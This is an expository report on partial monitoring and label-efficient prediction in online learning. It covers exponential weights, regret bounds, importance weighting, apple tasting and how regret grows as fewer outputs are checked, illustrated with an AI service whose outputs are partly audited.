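# Partial monitoring and label-efficient prediction: learning when only some outputs are checked

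## The basic setting: decisions whose errors are seen only if checked

Online learning, a part of machine learning theory, studies how to make a series of decisions when each must be made before the next case arrives. Its standard results assume that after every decision the learner finds out what the right decision would have been. That assumption often fails. A company that automates a thousand decisions a minute cannot pay people to check them all, and a spam filter that deletes a message doesn't find out whether the message mattered. Two branches of the theory deal with such cases. In label-efficient prediction, the learner may ask for the right answer only a limited number of times. In partial monitoring, the learner's action determines what it sees. Nearly all the tools in both branches come from the standard theory, so this report explains that first.

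### One round

Suppose an AI service produces T = 1,000,000 outputs, one per request. It has N = 16 candidate rules, such as 16 versions of a classifier, and follows one of them for each request. The literature calls each rule an "expert". A reviewer, meaning a person or a trusted process that can establish the right answer, has time to check some of the outputs, but far fewer than a million.

Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, write out a protocol for this situation. In slightly more general form, each round goes as follows:

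1. An input arrives, together with the answer that each candidate rule gives to it. The right answer exists, but the learner does not see it.
2. The learner commits to an output, possibly after tossing a coin.
3. The output causes a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as it gets). Each of the other rules would have caused a loss of its own.
4. The learner sees some signal about these losses, or sees nothing. In the version with checks, the learner itself decides whether to ask.

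The loss in step 3 counts whether or not anyone checks the output. A check happens after the output has gone out, so it cannot correct an error and only gives the learner information for later rounds.

### Regret, and why it is not the same as harm

If we assume nothing about the sequence of inputs and right answers, a learner's total loss cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) illustrates this with a forecaster who must predict each morning whether it will rain. Against the worst possible weather, no method beats random guessing. The paper therefore compares the forecaster with the best of N given rules on the same weather. If the weather is pure noise, the rules also do badly, so the forecaster can easily do about as well as the best of them. The hard sequences are those with a pattern that one of the rules exploits,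 because the forecaster must quickly identify that rule.

The measure that results is regret:

Regret = (total loss of the learner) − (total loss of the best single rule, chosen in hindsight)

Regret can be negative, since a learner that switches between rules at the right moments may beat every one of them. Total harm is the best rule's loss plus the regret, and the theory only bounds the regret. If the best of the 16 rules is wrong on 20% of requests, a learner with zero regret still sends out 200,000 wrong answers. A better learning method would not help much here, so someone has to write a better rule.

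### Where the sequence comes from

Guarantees depend on what one assumes about the inputs and losses. In a random sequence, each round is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. For an adversarial sequence one assumes nothing, so a guarantee must hold even if an opponent chooses every round to harm the learner. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) illustrates the opponent with a rigged casino whose owner sets the payoff of every slot machine at every moment.

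Against such an opponent, the learner has to randomize. If the learner uses no coin tosses, the opponent can compute each output in advance and make it wrong, so the learner makes 1,000,000 errors in 1,000,000 rounds. If there are two rules that always give opposite answers to yes/no questions, exactly one of them is wrong in each round. The better rule therefore makes at most 500,000 errors, and the regret is at least half the number of rounds. Coin tosses that the opponent cannot foresee prevent this. They also make the regret a random quantity, so the bounds below are on its average over the learner's coin tosses.

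Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi distinguish an oblivious opponent, who fixes the whole sequence regardless of what the learner does, from a non-oblivious one, who reacts to the learner. Regret is hard to interpret when the opponent reacts, because it compares the learner with a rule on the sequence that occurred, and users might have sent different requests if the service had followed that rule throughout.

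### Exponential weights

One simple algorithm underlies most of what follows. Vovk proposed it in 1990, and Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Freund and Schapire (1997) developed it further, according to the short history in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025). Give every rule a weight of 1. In each round, pick a rule at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and do what it recommends. Then, once the losses of all the rules are known, update each weight:

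new weight of rule i = old weight of rule i × exp(−η × loss of rule i)

A rule with zero loss keeps its weight. The number η, the learning rate, sets how hard an error hits. For any η the expected regret satisfies

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8

Let W be the sum of the weights, which starts at N. At the end, W is at least the weight of the best rule, exp(−η × L), where L is that rule's total loss. Each round multiplies W by at most exp(−η × ℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the learner's expected loss in that round. The η²/8 term comes from a standard inequality of Hoeffding's about averages of bounded quantities. Multiplying these factors over all T rounds gives an upper bound on the final W. Comparing it with the lower bound, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the claimed bound.

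The first term is the price of starting out ignorant, and it shrinks if the learner reacts strongly. The second is the price of reacting to noise, and it shrinks if the learner reacts weakly. They balance at η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

For the AI service η is about 0.0047. A single error reduces a rule's weight by less than half a percent, but a rule that has fallen 1,000 errors behind the leader has less than 1% of the leader's weight. Each of the two terms is about 589, so the bound is about 1,177 extra errors in a million outputs when the learner finds out the right answer every time. Adding rules raises the bound slowly, because it depends on N only through the logarithm. With 256 rules instead of 16 it would be about 1,665, which is larger by a factor of √2. Not knowing T beforehand raises the bound by the same factor. For that case, *On Theorem 2.3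 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010), a note on a proof in the field's standard textbook, gives a learning rate that declines from round to round and a bound of √(T ln N).

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1995 that when N and T are both large, the smallest regret any algorithm can guarantee approaches √(T ln N / 2), including the constant factor. Their argument uses coin flips for both the right answers and the predictions of the N rules. Every learner is then wrong half the time on average, but one rule will be ahead of the rest by luck, and the learner has no way of knowing which. With 16 rules and a million rounds, a normal approximation puts the luckiest rule about 880 errors better than chance, so the worst-case regret in the running example lies between about 880 and 1,177.

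### When one rule is perfect

These figures are for the agnostic case, in which no rule needs to be perfect. In the realizable case, some rule is never wrong. Castro and colleagues analyze this case for yes/no answers. The learner drops each rule at its first error and follows the majority of those that remain. Whenever the learner is wrong, it drops at least half of the remaining rules, because they were wrong too. Sixteen rules can be halved only four times before one is left, so the service makes at most log₂ 16 = 4 errors in a million rounds.

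Regret bounds between 4 and 1,177 are also possible, depending on how many errors the best rule makes. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gave a close relative of exponential weights whose regret is at most √(L ln N) + (log₂ N)/2, provided the learner knows the best rule's total loss L in advance. If the best rule makes 1,000 errors in the million rounds, the bound is about 55 extra errors. If it makes 200,000, the bound is about 747. The square root of T is a worst-case figure, and regret is far lower when the best rule makes few errors.

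### What the learner gets to see

The exponential weights update needs full feedback, meaning the loss of every rule in every round, including the 15 rules that the service did not follow. A check that reveals the right answer provides this feedback because the service can then compare all 16 recommendations with that answer.

With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler facing a row of machines learns only what the one he played paid out. For yes/no questions, this is as informative as seeing the losses of both answers, because a learner who finds out that "yes" was wrong can infer that "no" was right. The restriction matters when there are many possible outputs. For example, a customer's complaint about a badly written summary doesn't show whether the other 15 rules would have produced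 a better one.

Under silence, the learner gets no feedback, so it cannot learn. Suppose again that two rules always disagree, and that the first is always right in one possible world and the second in another. Without feedback, the learner behaves identically in both worlds. Its expected errors in the two worlds add up to 1,000,000, so in one of them it makes at least 500,000 errors on average, while the better rule makes none.

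In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) treat full and bandit feedback as problems with the same losses but different signals. Partial monitoring generalizes this to arbitrary losses and signals. In the reviewer's case, checked rounds give full feedback and unchecked rounds give none.

### Importance weighting

A learner can run exponential weights when most of the losses are missing by filling in estimates of them. Suppose the service produces short answers and long answers, and 20 of each are wrong. The reviewer checks each long answer with probability 1/2 and each short one with probability 1/20. On average the checks find 10 wrong long answers and 1 wrong short one, so someone who only counted the errors found would conclude that ten times as many long answers as short ones are wrong.

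Importance weighting corrects this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of having observed it. A wrong long answer that the reviewer finds counts as 2, a wrong short answer counts as 20, and whatever the reviewer did not check counts as 0. The averages are then 20 and 20, as they should be. In general, if a loss ℓ comes to light with probability q, the average of the estimate is

q × (ℓ/q) + (1 − q) × 0 = ℓ

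This holds for any q above zero and needs no assumption about where the losses come from. But the estimate is right only on average. In more than a third of runs, the reviewer would find none of the 20 wrong short answers, and the estimate would be 0. Finding one would make the estimate 20, and finding two would make it 40. The estimate of a single loss of 1 has variance 1/q − 1, which is 9 when q is a tenth and 99 when q is a hundredth.

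*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) uses the device to solve the bandit problem against an adversary. Its algorithm, Exp3, uses rewards instead of the losses above. Most of the time it picks a rule according to the weights, and with a small probability γ it picks one uniformly at random. It divides the reward it receives by the probability of the pick, credits the other rules with zero, and updates the weights exponentially. The uniform picks keep every probability at γ/N or more, which limits how large any single estimate can be. Without them, the algorithm might also never retry a rule that starts badly and improves later.

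Exp3's expected regret is at most 2.63 √(TN ln N), about 17,500 in the running example against 1,177 with full feedback. Part of that gap comes from the analysis. Lattimore and Szepesvári lowered the guarantee to √(2NT), about 5,700, though they prove only that a suitable learner exists and do not construct it. The factor √N is unavoidable because the learner has to spread its observations over N rules. Auer and colleagues proved that, even without a malicious opponent, for any learner and any T there are ordinary random payoffs that force a regret of order √(NT).

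The same method works for checks. In Castro and colleagues' update, the learner decides at random whether to check, with probability q of checking. If it checks, it divides every rule's loss by q before updating the weights. Otherwise, it leaves the weights unchanged. When q = 1, this is ordinary exponential weights. When q = 1/100 and the learning rate is still 0.0047, a single error found by a check counts as a hundred and reduces a rule's weight by 38%. The learner would then keep switching between rules because of a few errors. It needs a lower learning rate to prevent this, so fewer checks generally mean more regret.

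### Two questions

Helmbold and Panizza proposed this variant of the problem in 1997. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, describe it as prediction in which the forecaster does not observe the true value unless he asks for it, "which he cannot do too often". Write m for the number of checks and p = m/T for the audit rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer checks. The first question is how regret depends on m. If 1,000,000 checks keep the service within 1,177 errors of its best rule, how close would 10,000 checks, an audit rate of 1%, keep it? The second question is which 10,000 outputs the reviewer should check. Choosing them at random is simple and gives an opponent nothing to exploit, but it uses some checks on requests where all 16 rules give the same answer, which cannot help the learner choose among the rules.

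## Apple tasting: errors seen only on accepted items (1992–2007)

Five years before Helmbold and Panizza limited the number of checks, Helmbold had worked on a related problem in which the learner cannot ask for checks at all. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, describe a learner who accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on the items it accepts. The name comes from sorting apples when the only way to find out whether an apple is rotten is to bite into it. In the journal version, Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, call the two kinds of item good and bad, which gives four possible outcomes:

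| | Good item | Bad item |
|---|---|---|
| Learner accepts | no loss, learner finds out | loss of 1, learner finds out |
| Learner rejects | loss of 1, no feedback | no loss, no feedback |

A spam filter gets feedback only on the emails it delivers if users never look in the spam folder. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) adds the example of predicting whether a prisoner will commit another crime. If the prediction keeps him in prison, nobody finds out whether it was correct.

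The learner gets full feedback when it accepts an item and none when it rejects one, so every acceptance is also a check. The check adds an error only if the item is bad. Later authors treat apple tasting as one of the simplest partial monitoring games.

### How a false rejection can repeat forever

Suppose a system screens a million grant applications. Applicants can include any of nine documents, and an application is good if it contains all the required ones, but the system doesn't know which those are. It starts with a list of all nine and accepts an application only if it contains every document on the list. Whenever a rejected application turns out to be good, the system removes from the list the documents that application lacked, since they weren't required.

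Each such discovery removes at least one document from the list, so with full feedback the system makes at most nine errors in a million applications. It never accepts a bad application, because the list always includes every required document.

With apple tasting feedback, the same system never improves. It accepts only applications with all nine documents. These are all good, so the feedback never contradicts its list of required documents. If only one document is required, and half a million applicants include that one but leave out another, the system rejects them all.

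This happens to any standard learner that changes only when it sees a right answer. A rejection leaves the learner unchanged, so if the same item comes back, the learner rejects it again. False acceptances don't persist this way because the learner sees all of them. Helmbold and colleagues therefore count the two kinds of error separately. M+ is the largest number of false acceptances that a given learner can make under full feedback, and M− is the largest number of false rejections. The screening system has M+ = 0 and M− = 9.

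The harm from apple tasting feedback depends heavily on whether the errors are false acceptances or false rejections. Suppose an application were good if it contained at least one document from some unknown set. The system could start by accepting any application with at least one of the nine documents. If it accepted a bad one, it would remove that application's documents from the list. It would again make at most nine errors, but all of them would be false acceptances, which the system sees, so apple tasting feedback would do no harm.

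### Accepting some rejects at random

The remedy is a conversion that works for any deterministic learner with known limits on its errors. Raman and colleagues set it out together with a proof. The converted learner does the following in each round:

1. It gives the item to the standard learner and notes whether that learner would accept or reject it.
2. If the standard learner would accept, the converted learner accepts.
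3. If the standard learner would reject, the converted learner tosses a biased coin. It accepts with probability q and rejects otherwise.
4. After an acceptance, it passes the item and the right answer to the standard learner, which updates as usual. After a rejection, it passes on nothing, and the standard learner continues as if the round had never happened.

The standard learner thus receives only some of the rounds, but with full feedback on each. Its limits M+ and M− hold for every sequence on which some rule is perfect, so they also hold for this shorter sequence.

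Two of the three remaining kinds of error involve accepting a bad item. In the first, the standard learner accepts the item. The converted learner receives feedback on all of these errors, so there are at most M+ of them. In the second, the coin makes the converted learner accept a bad item that the standard learner would have rejected. This can happen in at most T rounds, so it adds at most qT errors on average.

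The third kind is the false rejection. Each time the standard learner is about to reject a good item, the coin corrects it with probability q. On average it takes 1/q such occasions before the coin comes up "accept" and the standard learner finds out about its mistake, and the converted learner rejects a good item on all of them except the last. The standard learner can make at most M− such discoveries before it stops rejecting good items, so the total is at most M− × (1/q − 1). Adding the three together gives

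expected errors ≤ M+ + qT + M−/q − M−

A larger q raises the second term and lowers the third. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at q = √(M−/T), and the bound becomes

expected errors ≤ M+ + 2√(T × M−)

if we ignore the small saving of M−.

For the screening system, q = √(9/1,000,000) = 0.003, so it accepts about 3 in every 1,000 applications it would otherwise have rejected. This causes at most 3,000 false acceptances. The system also makes about 3,000 false rejections before it has found all nine mistakes in its list. The total is about 6,000 errors, compared with 9 under full feedback.

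That is a large increase, but still only 0.6% of the applications. Since the bound grows with the square root of T, the share falls as the sequence gets longer. With 100 million applications, the bound would be 60,000 errors, or 0.06%.

The bound depends on q, the share of would-be rejections that the system accepts. If q were 3%, the bound would be about 30,300, nearly all of it from accepting bad applications. At 0.03% the bound would be about the same, but nearly all of it would come from mistakes that the system took too long to discover.

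### How much of this is unavoidable

Helmbold and colleagues also proved a lower bound, in which M+ and M− have a slightly different meaning. They no longer describe one particular learner. They are now any two numbers such that an opponent can force every deterministic learner, even with full feedback, to make at least M+ false acceptances or at least M− false rejections. Every learner with apple tasting feedback, including every randomized one, then makes at least

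½ × min(½√(T × M−), M+)

errors on average in the worst case.

With T = 1,000,000 and M− = 9, the first quantity in the minimum is 1,500. If M+ is at least that large, no learner can guarantee fewer than 750 errors. The conversion's 6,000 is eight times as many, but both figures grow with the square root of T, so no better method could guarantee only a handful of errors.

A simplified version of a construction that Raman and colleagues use for a bound of their own shows where the square root comes from. The learner sees 1,000 kinds of item, one kind at a time, with 1,000 copies of each. At most one kind is good. The opponent knows the learner's method but not its coin tosses. If the learner is more likely than not to accept at least one copy of a kind, the opponent makes that kind bad, and the learner makes at least half an error on it on average. If the learner is more likely to reject all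 1,000 copies, the opponent makes that kind good, and the learner makes at least 500 errors on average. The learner therefore averages at least 500 errors in total, either from half an error on each of the 1,000 kinds or from 500 errors on the one good kind, although it would make at most one error with full feedback.

M+ appears in the minimum because a learner can sometimes avoid false rejections. The screening system could accept every application that might still be good given what it has seen. All its errors would then be false acceptances, and each would rule out at least one possible list of required documents. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible lists, so it would make at most 511 errors. For nine documents, this bound is much lower than the conversion's. With 30 documents, there are over a billion possible lists, so this bound is useless for a million applications, while the conversion's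 bound rises only to about 11,000.

The best method therefore depends on how many false acceptances a learner must make to avoid a false rejection. The 1992 paper gives a strategy for trading one kind of error against the other under full feedback, which it describes as exactly optimal in one sense, including the constants. It uses this strategy to build a general-purpose apple tasting algorithm. The paper also gives a simpler conversion for items that arrive at random, and nearly optimal algorithms for several standard classes, including the two kinds of document rule above.

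These bounds all assume that some rule is perfect. The original work left open the agnostic case, in which no rule need be perfect, and Raman and colleagues later settled it up to a slowly growing factor. They also determined exactly which classes of rules a learner can learn when one rule is perfect. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives a variation of exponential weights that needs no coin tosses.

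### Sculley's experiments

Under the conversion, every item the learner would reject has the same chance of being accepted, whether the learner is almost sure that the item is bad or nearly undecided. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (Sculley, 2007) tested the conversion on practical problems. According to later authors, it covered spam filtering and document classification in which one class is much rarer than the other.

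One-sided feedback can severely impair older methods such as the Perceptron. The Perceptron classifies an item by adding up a weight for each of its features, accepts the item if the total is high enough, and changes the weights only after an error. In apple tasting, the only errors revealed are false acceptances, and each correction lowers the scores of similar items. The Perceptron therefore accepts fewer and fewer items and gets less and less feedback.

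The conversion can repair such learners, but Sculley found that it may request more labels than they need to perform well. Two alternatives could do significantly better, even when one class was rare. The first requests labels mainly for items the learner is unsure about. In one such rule, by Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni, the learner requests a label with probability b/(b + z), where z measures how far the item is from the borderline and b is a number the user sets. With b = 1, the learner always requests a label for an item on the borderline, but does so only a tenth of the time when z = 9.

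The second alternative was to use a margin-based learner with no special changes. Such a learner requires known good items to be some distance from the borderline, not just on the right side of it, so it also adjusts after correct decisions that were too close. Sculley calls the method's success somewhat surprising and explains it as implicit active learning combined with greedy exploration. Presumably the required distance pushes the borderline out beyond the known good items, so the learner accepts some doubtful items and finds out whether they were good.

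The random acceptances can still help, even though ordinary mail doesn't usually require them. The conversion's guarantee holds for the worst possible sequence, and ordinary mail is much easier than that. Spammers try to fool filters, but they want their messages delivered, and a filter gets feedback on what it delivers. The errors it can't see are mostly legitimate messages from people who aren't trying to fool anyone. A margin-based learner does well under these conditions without random acceptances. But if it starts out confidently rejecting a whole category of good mail, it is in the same position as the screening system with its list of nine documents.

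### STAP and the labelling of text

Another practical drawback of the conversion is that the user must know both M− and T in advance to set q = √(M−/T). STAP, another algorithm by the original authors, uses running counts instead. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, give STAP's probability of tasting an apple that looks bad as √((m + 1)/t), where t is the number of apples tasted so far and m is the number of mistakes. After 10,000 apples, this probability is 1% with no mistakes and 3% with eight.

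Brantley and colleagues used STAP in LEAQI, a system that learns to label the words of a text, for example marking the names of people and organizations. When LEAQI's prediction for a word is uncertain, it can take a free label from a crude method, such as looking the word up in a list, or pay a human annotator for one. A second classifier predicts whether the annotator would disagree with the free label. If it predicts disagreement, LEAQI gets the annotator's label, which shows whether the prediction was right. Otherwise, LEAQI uses the free label and the prediction is never checked.

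Asking the annotator corresponds to tasting the apple. A wrong prediction of agreement is especially harmful because it puts a wrong label into LEAQI's training data. STAP therefore makes LEAQI sometimes ask even when the classifier predicts agreement. LEAQI keeps separate counts for each label the crude method can give, and asks more often about the common ones. Most words in a text are not names, so a classifier can be right nearly all the time by predicting agreement on "not a name", but it would then miss the rare disagreements, which are the ones worth finding.

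The experiments tested LEAQI on finding names in English news, finding key phrases in scientific articles and tagging parts of speech in modern Greek, with a simulated annotator and three runs per setting. Without apple tasting, LEAQI learned faster on the first two tasks but ended up substantially less accurate. The list used for names shows how this can happen. Of the words it marked as names, 88% were names, but it found only 27% of all the names, so a system that relied on it too readily would learn to miss most of them.

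Apple tasting made little difference on the Greek task. The crude method there was a small dictionary that gave 90% of the words a default label, so disagreement was probably too common for the classifier to miss. On the English names, even the full system never quite matched a simpler one that asked the annotator about every word it was unsure of. Brantley and colleagues think this is probably because the second classifier became too confident too quickly, especially about words the list did not mark as names.

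## How regret falls as more labels are bought (1997–2005)

In apple tasting, a check counts as a mistake only if the item is bad. When a human specialist has to supply the right answer, every check takes the specialist's time, whatever the answer is. Sorting web documents is a typical case, since software can collect millions of them but only people can classify them reliably. In *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, Helmbold and Panizza (1997) therefore counted checks and mistakes separately and asked which combinations of the two a learner can guarantee.

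They studied yes/no questions and assumed that one of the N candidate rules is perfect. They counted a wrong prediction as a mistake only if the learner did not check it, because a learner that asks for the answer could wait for it before acting. Counting the checked errors too would add at most log₂ N to the total for the methods below.

### Why few mistakes can require N − 1 checks

As under full feedback, the learner follows the majority of the surviving rules, which are now those that no check has contradicted. If these rules all agree, their answer must be right, because the perfect rule is one of them. A learner that checks whenever they disagree therefore makes no unchecked mistakes.

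The learner may need many checks, though. Suppose there are 1,024 rules, of which one predicts "yes" and the other 1,023 predict "no". If the right answer is "no", the check removes only one rule. The opponent can repeat this with a different rule each time, until the learner has made 1,023 checks and only the perfect rule is left.

Skipping some of these checks doesn't help if the sequence can go on forever. The opponent repeats the same split until the learner checks it. If the learner is certain to check eventually, the opponent makes the answer "no", and the check removes one rule. If there is some chance that the learner never checks, the opponent makes the answer "yes". The learner may then follow the wrong majority forever, so its average number of mistakes grows without limit. A majority-following learner must therefore be ready to make N − 1 checks to have a limit on its mistakes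 that holds for every sequence length T.

### How many mistakes 300 checks allow

Suppose T = 100,000, N = 1,024 and the learner can afford L = 300 checks on average. Helmbold and Panizza prove that if L is at most N/3, an opponent can force a majority-following learner to make at least

2T/(9L)

mistakes on average, which here is 74.

The opponent uses 3L = 900 of the rules and divides the sequence into 900 blocks of about 111 rounds. Only the first rule predicts "yes" in the first block, only the second rule does in the second block, and so on. The opponent secretly picks one of the 900 rules at random to be perfect, so the right answer is "yes" throughout that rule's block and "no" everywhere else. The learner has 300 checks for 900 blocks, so the chance that it checks anything in that block is at most 1/3. If it doesn't, it follows the majority and makes about 111 mistakes there. Its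 expected number of mistakes is therefore at least about two thirds of 111, or 74.

For an upper bound, let the learner check with probability p = L/T whenever the survivors disagree. Each time it is wrong and also checks, at least half of the survivors turn out to be wrong and leave the list. This can happen at most log₂ N times. Before each such occasion the learner makes 1/p − 1 unchecked mistakes on average, by the same reasoning as for the random acceptances in apple tasting. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

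(1/p − 1) × log₂ N = (T − L)(log₂ N)/L

In the example p is 0.3%, so the learner makes about 332 mistakes for each halving of the list. The list can be halved at most ten times, so the total is at most about 3,323 mistakes.

Both bounds fall as 1/L, so doubling the number of checks roughly halves the number of mistakes. The bounds differ by a factor of 45, mostly because of the log₂ N in the upper bound.

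### Checking more often when the vote is close

The simple method is as likely to check a 512–512 split as a single dissenter. But a check on an even split always removes half of the rules, while a check on a single dissenter usually removes one. Helmbold and Panizza therefore let the probability of a check depend on r, the share of the survivors in the minority:

p(r) = log₂ N / (log₂ N + M × log₂(1/r))

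Here M is the number of mistakes that the learner is prepared to make.

The formula comes from giving the learner an allowance of M mistakes that shrinks with the list, so that it is M × (log₂ n)/(log₂ N) when n survivors remain. If the minority is right and the learner doesn't check, it makes one mistake. If it does check, only the minority survives, and the allowance falls by M × log₂(1/r)/(log₂ N). The formula gives the smallest probability of checking at which the expected fall in the allowance is as large as the expected number of mistakes. The learner therefore makes at most M mistakes on average.

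With 300 checks, M is about 610 instead of 3,323. The learner checks 1.6% of even splits and 0.16% of splits with a single dissenter. An opponent who always splits the survivors evenly uses up the list in ten checks, while one who always uses a single dissenter forces only about 164 checks in 100,000 rounds. The opponent who forces the most checks puts about one survivor in 44 in the minority, and the learner needs 300 checks against him.

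Castro and colleagues later used the same idea to make fewer checks without losing accuracy. Their learner checks an output with probability 1/log₂(1/r), where r is the fraction of rules in the minority. It always checks when the rules split evenly, and it checks one time in ten when a single rule among 1,024 disagrees with the rest. It makes at most log₂ N = 10 errors on average, including errors on unchecked outputs, which is the same guarantee a learner has when it checks every output. They show that no lower probability preserves this guarantee. The learner may still need up to 1,023 checks, because an opponent can make each check remove only one rule.

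Helmbold and Panizza also looked for the best method when the learner can make at most L checks. They treated the problem as a game between the learner and the opponent and found an efficient way to compute the best strategy, but no simple formula for its result. For example, suppose there are three rules, 100 rounds and one check. If the learner checks in the first round and the majority is right, two rules remain, and the opponent can make them disagree in the other 99 rounds. The learner can then only guess, so it makes 49.5 mistakes on average. The best strategy is to check with probability 2/101 in the first round and raise that probability as the end approaches, reaching 2/3 when two rounds are left. With this strategy, the learner averages at most 33 mistakes.

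For a given number of rules and checks, the result of the game is exactly proportional to T − L, the number of rounds without a check. With three rules and one check, it is (T − 1)/3. The best strategy follows the majority of the rules except when the vote is tied or the checks have run out, and it needs randomness mainly to decide when to check. Without that randomness, the opponent could make the majority right in the rounds the learner checks and wrong in the rest.

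### Without a perfect rule

All these methods discard a rule after a single error, so they would soon eliminate the best rule if every rule were sometimes wrong. In 2004 and 2005 work on label-efficient prediction, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues dropped the assumption of a perfect rule and found upper and lower bounds on the regret that match up to a constant factor. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) give the algorithm and a short proof in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*.

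The algorithm is exponential weights with the importance-weighted update described earlier. The learner checks each output with the same probability p = m/T, regardless of how the rules voted.

The proof again compares an upper bound on W, the sum of the weights, with the weight of a single rule, but with estimated losses in place of the true ones. In each round, the logarithm of W changes by at most

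−η × (average estimate) + (η²/2) × (average squared estimate)

where both averages are over the rules, weighted by their current shares of W. The estimates are right on average, so the first term adds up to −η times the learner's expected total loss. The second term measures the noise. An estimate is at most 1/p, so its square is at most 1/p². But it differs from zero only in the fraction p of rounds that the learner checks, so the squared estimate averages at most 1/p. Summing over T rounds, comparing the two bounds on W and dividing by η gives

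expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/(2p)

Fewer checks raise only the second term, the price of reacting to noise. The two terms are equal at η = √(2p ln N / T), and then

expected regret ≤ T × √(2 ln N / m)

In the running example, with a million outputs and 16 rules, 10,000 checks give a bound of about 23,500 extra errors. The same formula gives 2,355 when every output is checked, so checking a hundredth of the outputs makes the regret bound ten times larger. The 2,355 figure is twice the 1,177 calculated earlier because the analysis here is looser. For p = 1, its noise term is Tη/2, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives Tη/8.

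The learning rate for 10,000 checks is about 0.00024, so an error found by a check reduces a rule's weight by 2.3%, compared with 38% at the old rate of 0.0047.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also describe a "lazy" version of the algorithm, which chooses a new rule only after a check, so the service changes rules at most as often as it checks. This helps if the rules are versions of a large system that are hard to swap. The same bound holds against an opponent who fixes the sequence in advance.

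The bound is on the average over the learner's coin tosses, so the regret in a single run can be higher. The number of checks is also random and may exceed the budget. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi deal with both problems by slightly lowering p, the probability of checking each output. To be 99% sure of making at most 10,000 checks and keeping the regret within a stated limit, the learner would set p to 0.965% instead of 1%. That limit for a single run is about 211,000 extra errors, nine times the bound of 23,500 on the average. Much of the difference probably comes from loose constants in the proof.

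### Why a cleverer method would not help in the worst case

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that with two rules, one always answering "yes" and the other always "no", every learner that makes at most m checks has an expected regret of at least

0.14 × T/√m

on some sequence. For a million rounds and 10,000 checks this is 1,400.

Their argument uses a slightly biased coin. Before the first round, the opponent decides at random whether "yes" will be right with probability 50.25% or 49.75%, and then draws every right answer independently with that probability. In 10,000 checks, "yes" will be right 5,025 or 4,975 times on average. The count typically varies by about 50 in either direction by chance, so the learner cannot reliably tell the two cases apart. However it uses the checks, it will favour the wrong answer with a probability of at least 28%. A learner that favours the wrong answer throughout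 a million rounds makes 5,000 extra errors on average, so the expected number of extra errors is at least 28% of 5,000, or 1,400.

The worst bias for the learner is proportional to 1/√m, which is where the square root in the bound comes from. A larger bias would let the learner notice which answer is more common, and a smaller one would reduce the regret from choosing the wrong answer. The learner can't do better by choosing which rounds to check, because the rounds all look the same and each check is another toss of the same coin. The opponent only has to toss coins, without reacting to the learner.

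More rules make the problem harder because the learner has more to find out. Suppose there are four kinds of request, each with its own biased coin. A rule is a list of four answers, one for each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. The learner has about 2,500 checks for each coin, so the opponent can double the bias without making it easier to detect. In general there are log₂ N coins, and the lower bound scales as √(log₂ N / m), as the upper bound does.

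According to Castro and colleagues, tossing a coin to decide when to check is the best strategy in the worst case. On easier sequences, a learner can save many checks by looking at how much the rules disagree, even if no rule is perfect.

### What the audit rate buys

Dividing the bound by T gives the average regret per decision, √(2 ln N / m). It depends on the number of checks and not on the number of decisions, much as the margin of error in an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. For 16 rules and a million outputs, the bounds are:

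| Checks | Audit rate | Bound on regret | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 2,355 | 0.24% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 7,447 | 0.74% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 23,548 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 74,466 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 235,482 | 24% |

At audit rate p, the bound is √(2T ln N / p), which is the bound for full checking divided by √p. Halving the audit rate raises the bound by 41%. The service must check at least a quarter of its outputs to stay within twice the bound for full checking. Castro and colleagues conclude from the lower bound that a learner can keep its worst-case regret of order √T only if the number of checks grows in proportion to T.

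Now suppose the service grows from a million outputs to 100 million. If it still makes 10,000 checks, the bound rises a hundredfold to about 2.35 million extra errors, which is still about 2.4% of outputs. If it keeps checking 1% of outputs, it makes a million checks and the bound rises only tenfold, to about 235,000 extra errors, or 0.24% of outputs.

These figures come on top of the best rule's own errors, which no number of checks can remove.

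### How slowly the number of checks can grow

The regret per decision, averaged over the learner's coin tosses, tends to zero as long as m keeps growing, however slowly. Hannan consistency is a stronger requirement. It means that, over an infinite sequence, the regret per decision in the actual run tends to zero with probability one. In a 2004 conference paper, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that about (ln T)(ln ln T)² checks in the first T rounds are enough for Hannan consistency. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi need only slightly more than log T × log log T.

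The learner achieves this by dividing time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and starting afresh in each. A million rounds contain only about 20 such periods, so if each needs a few checks, the total grows roughly like the logarithm of T. The number of checks per period also has to grow a little, to make later failures so unlikely that only finitely many periods fail. Since the periods keep doubling in length, the effect of those failures on the average shrinks to zero.

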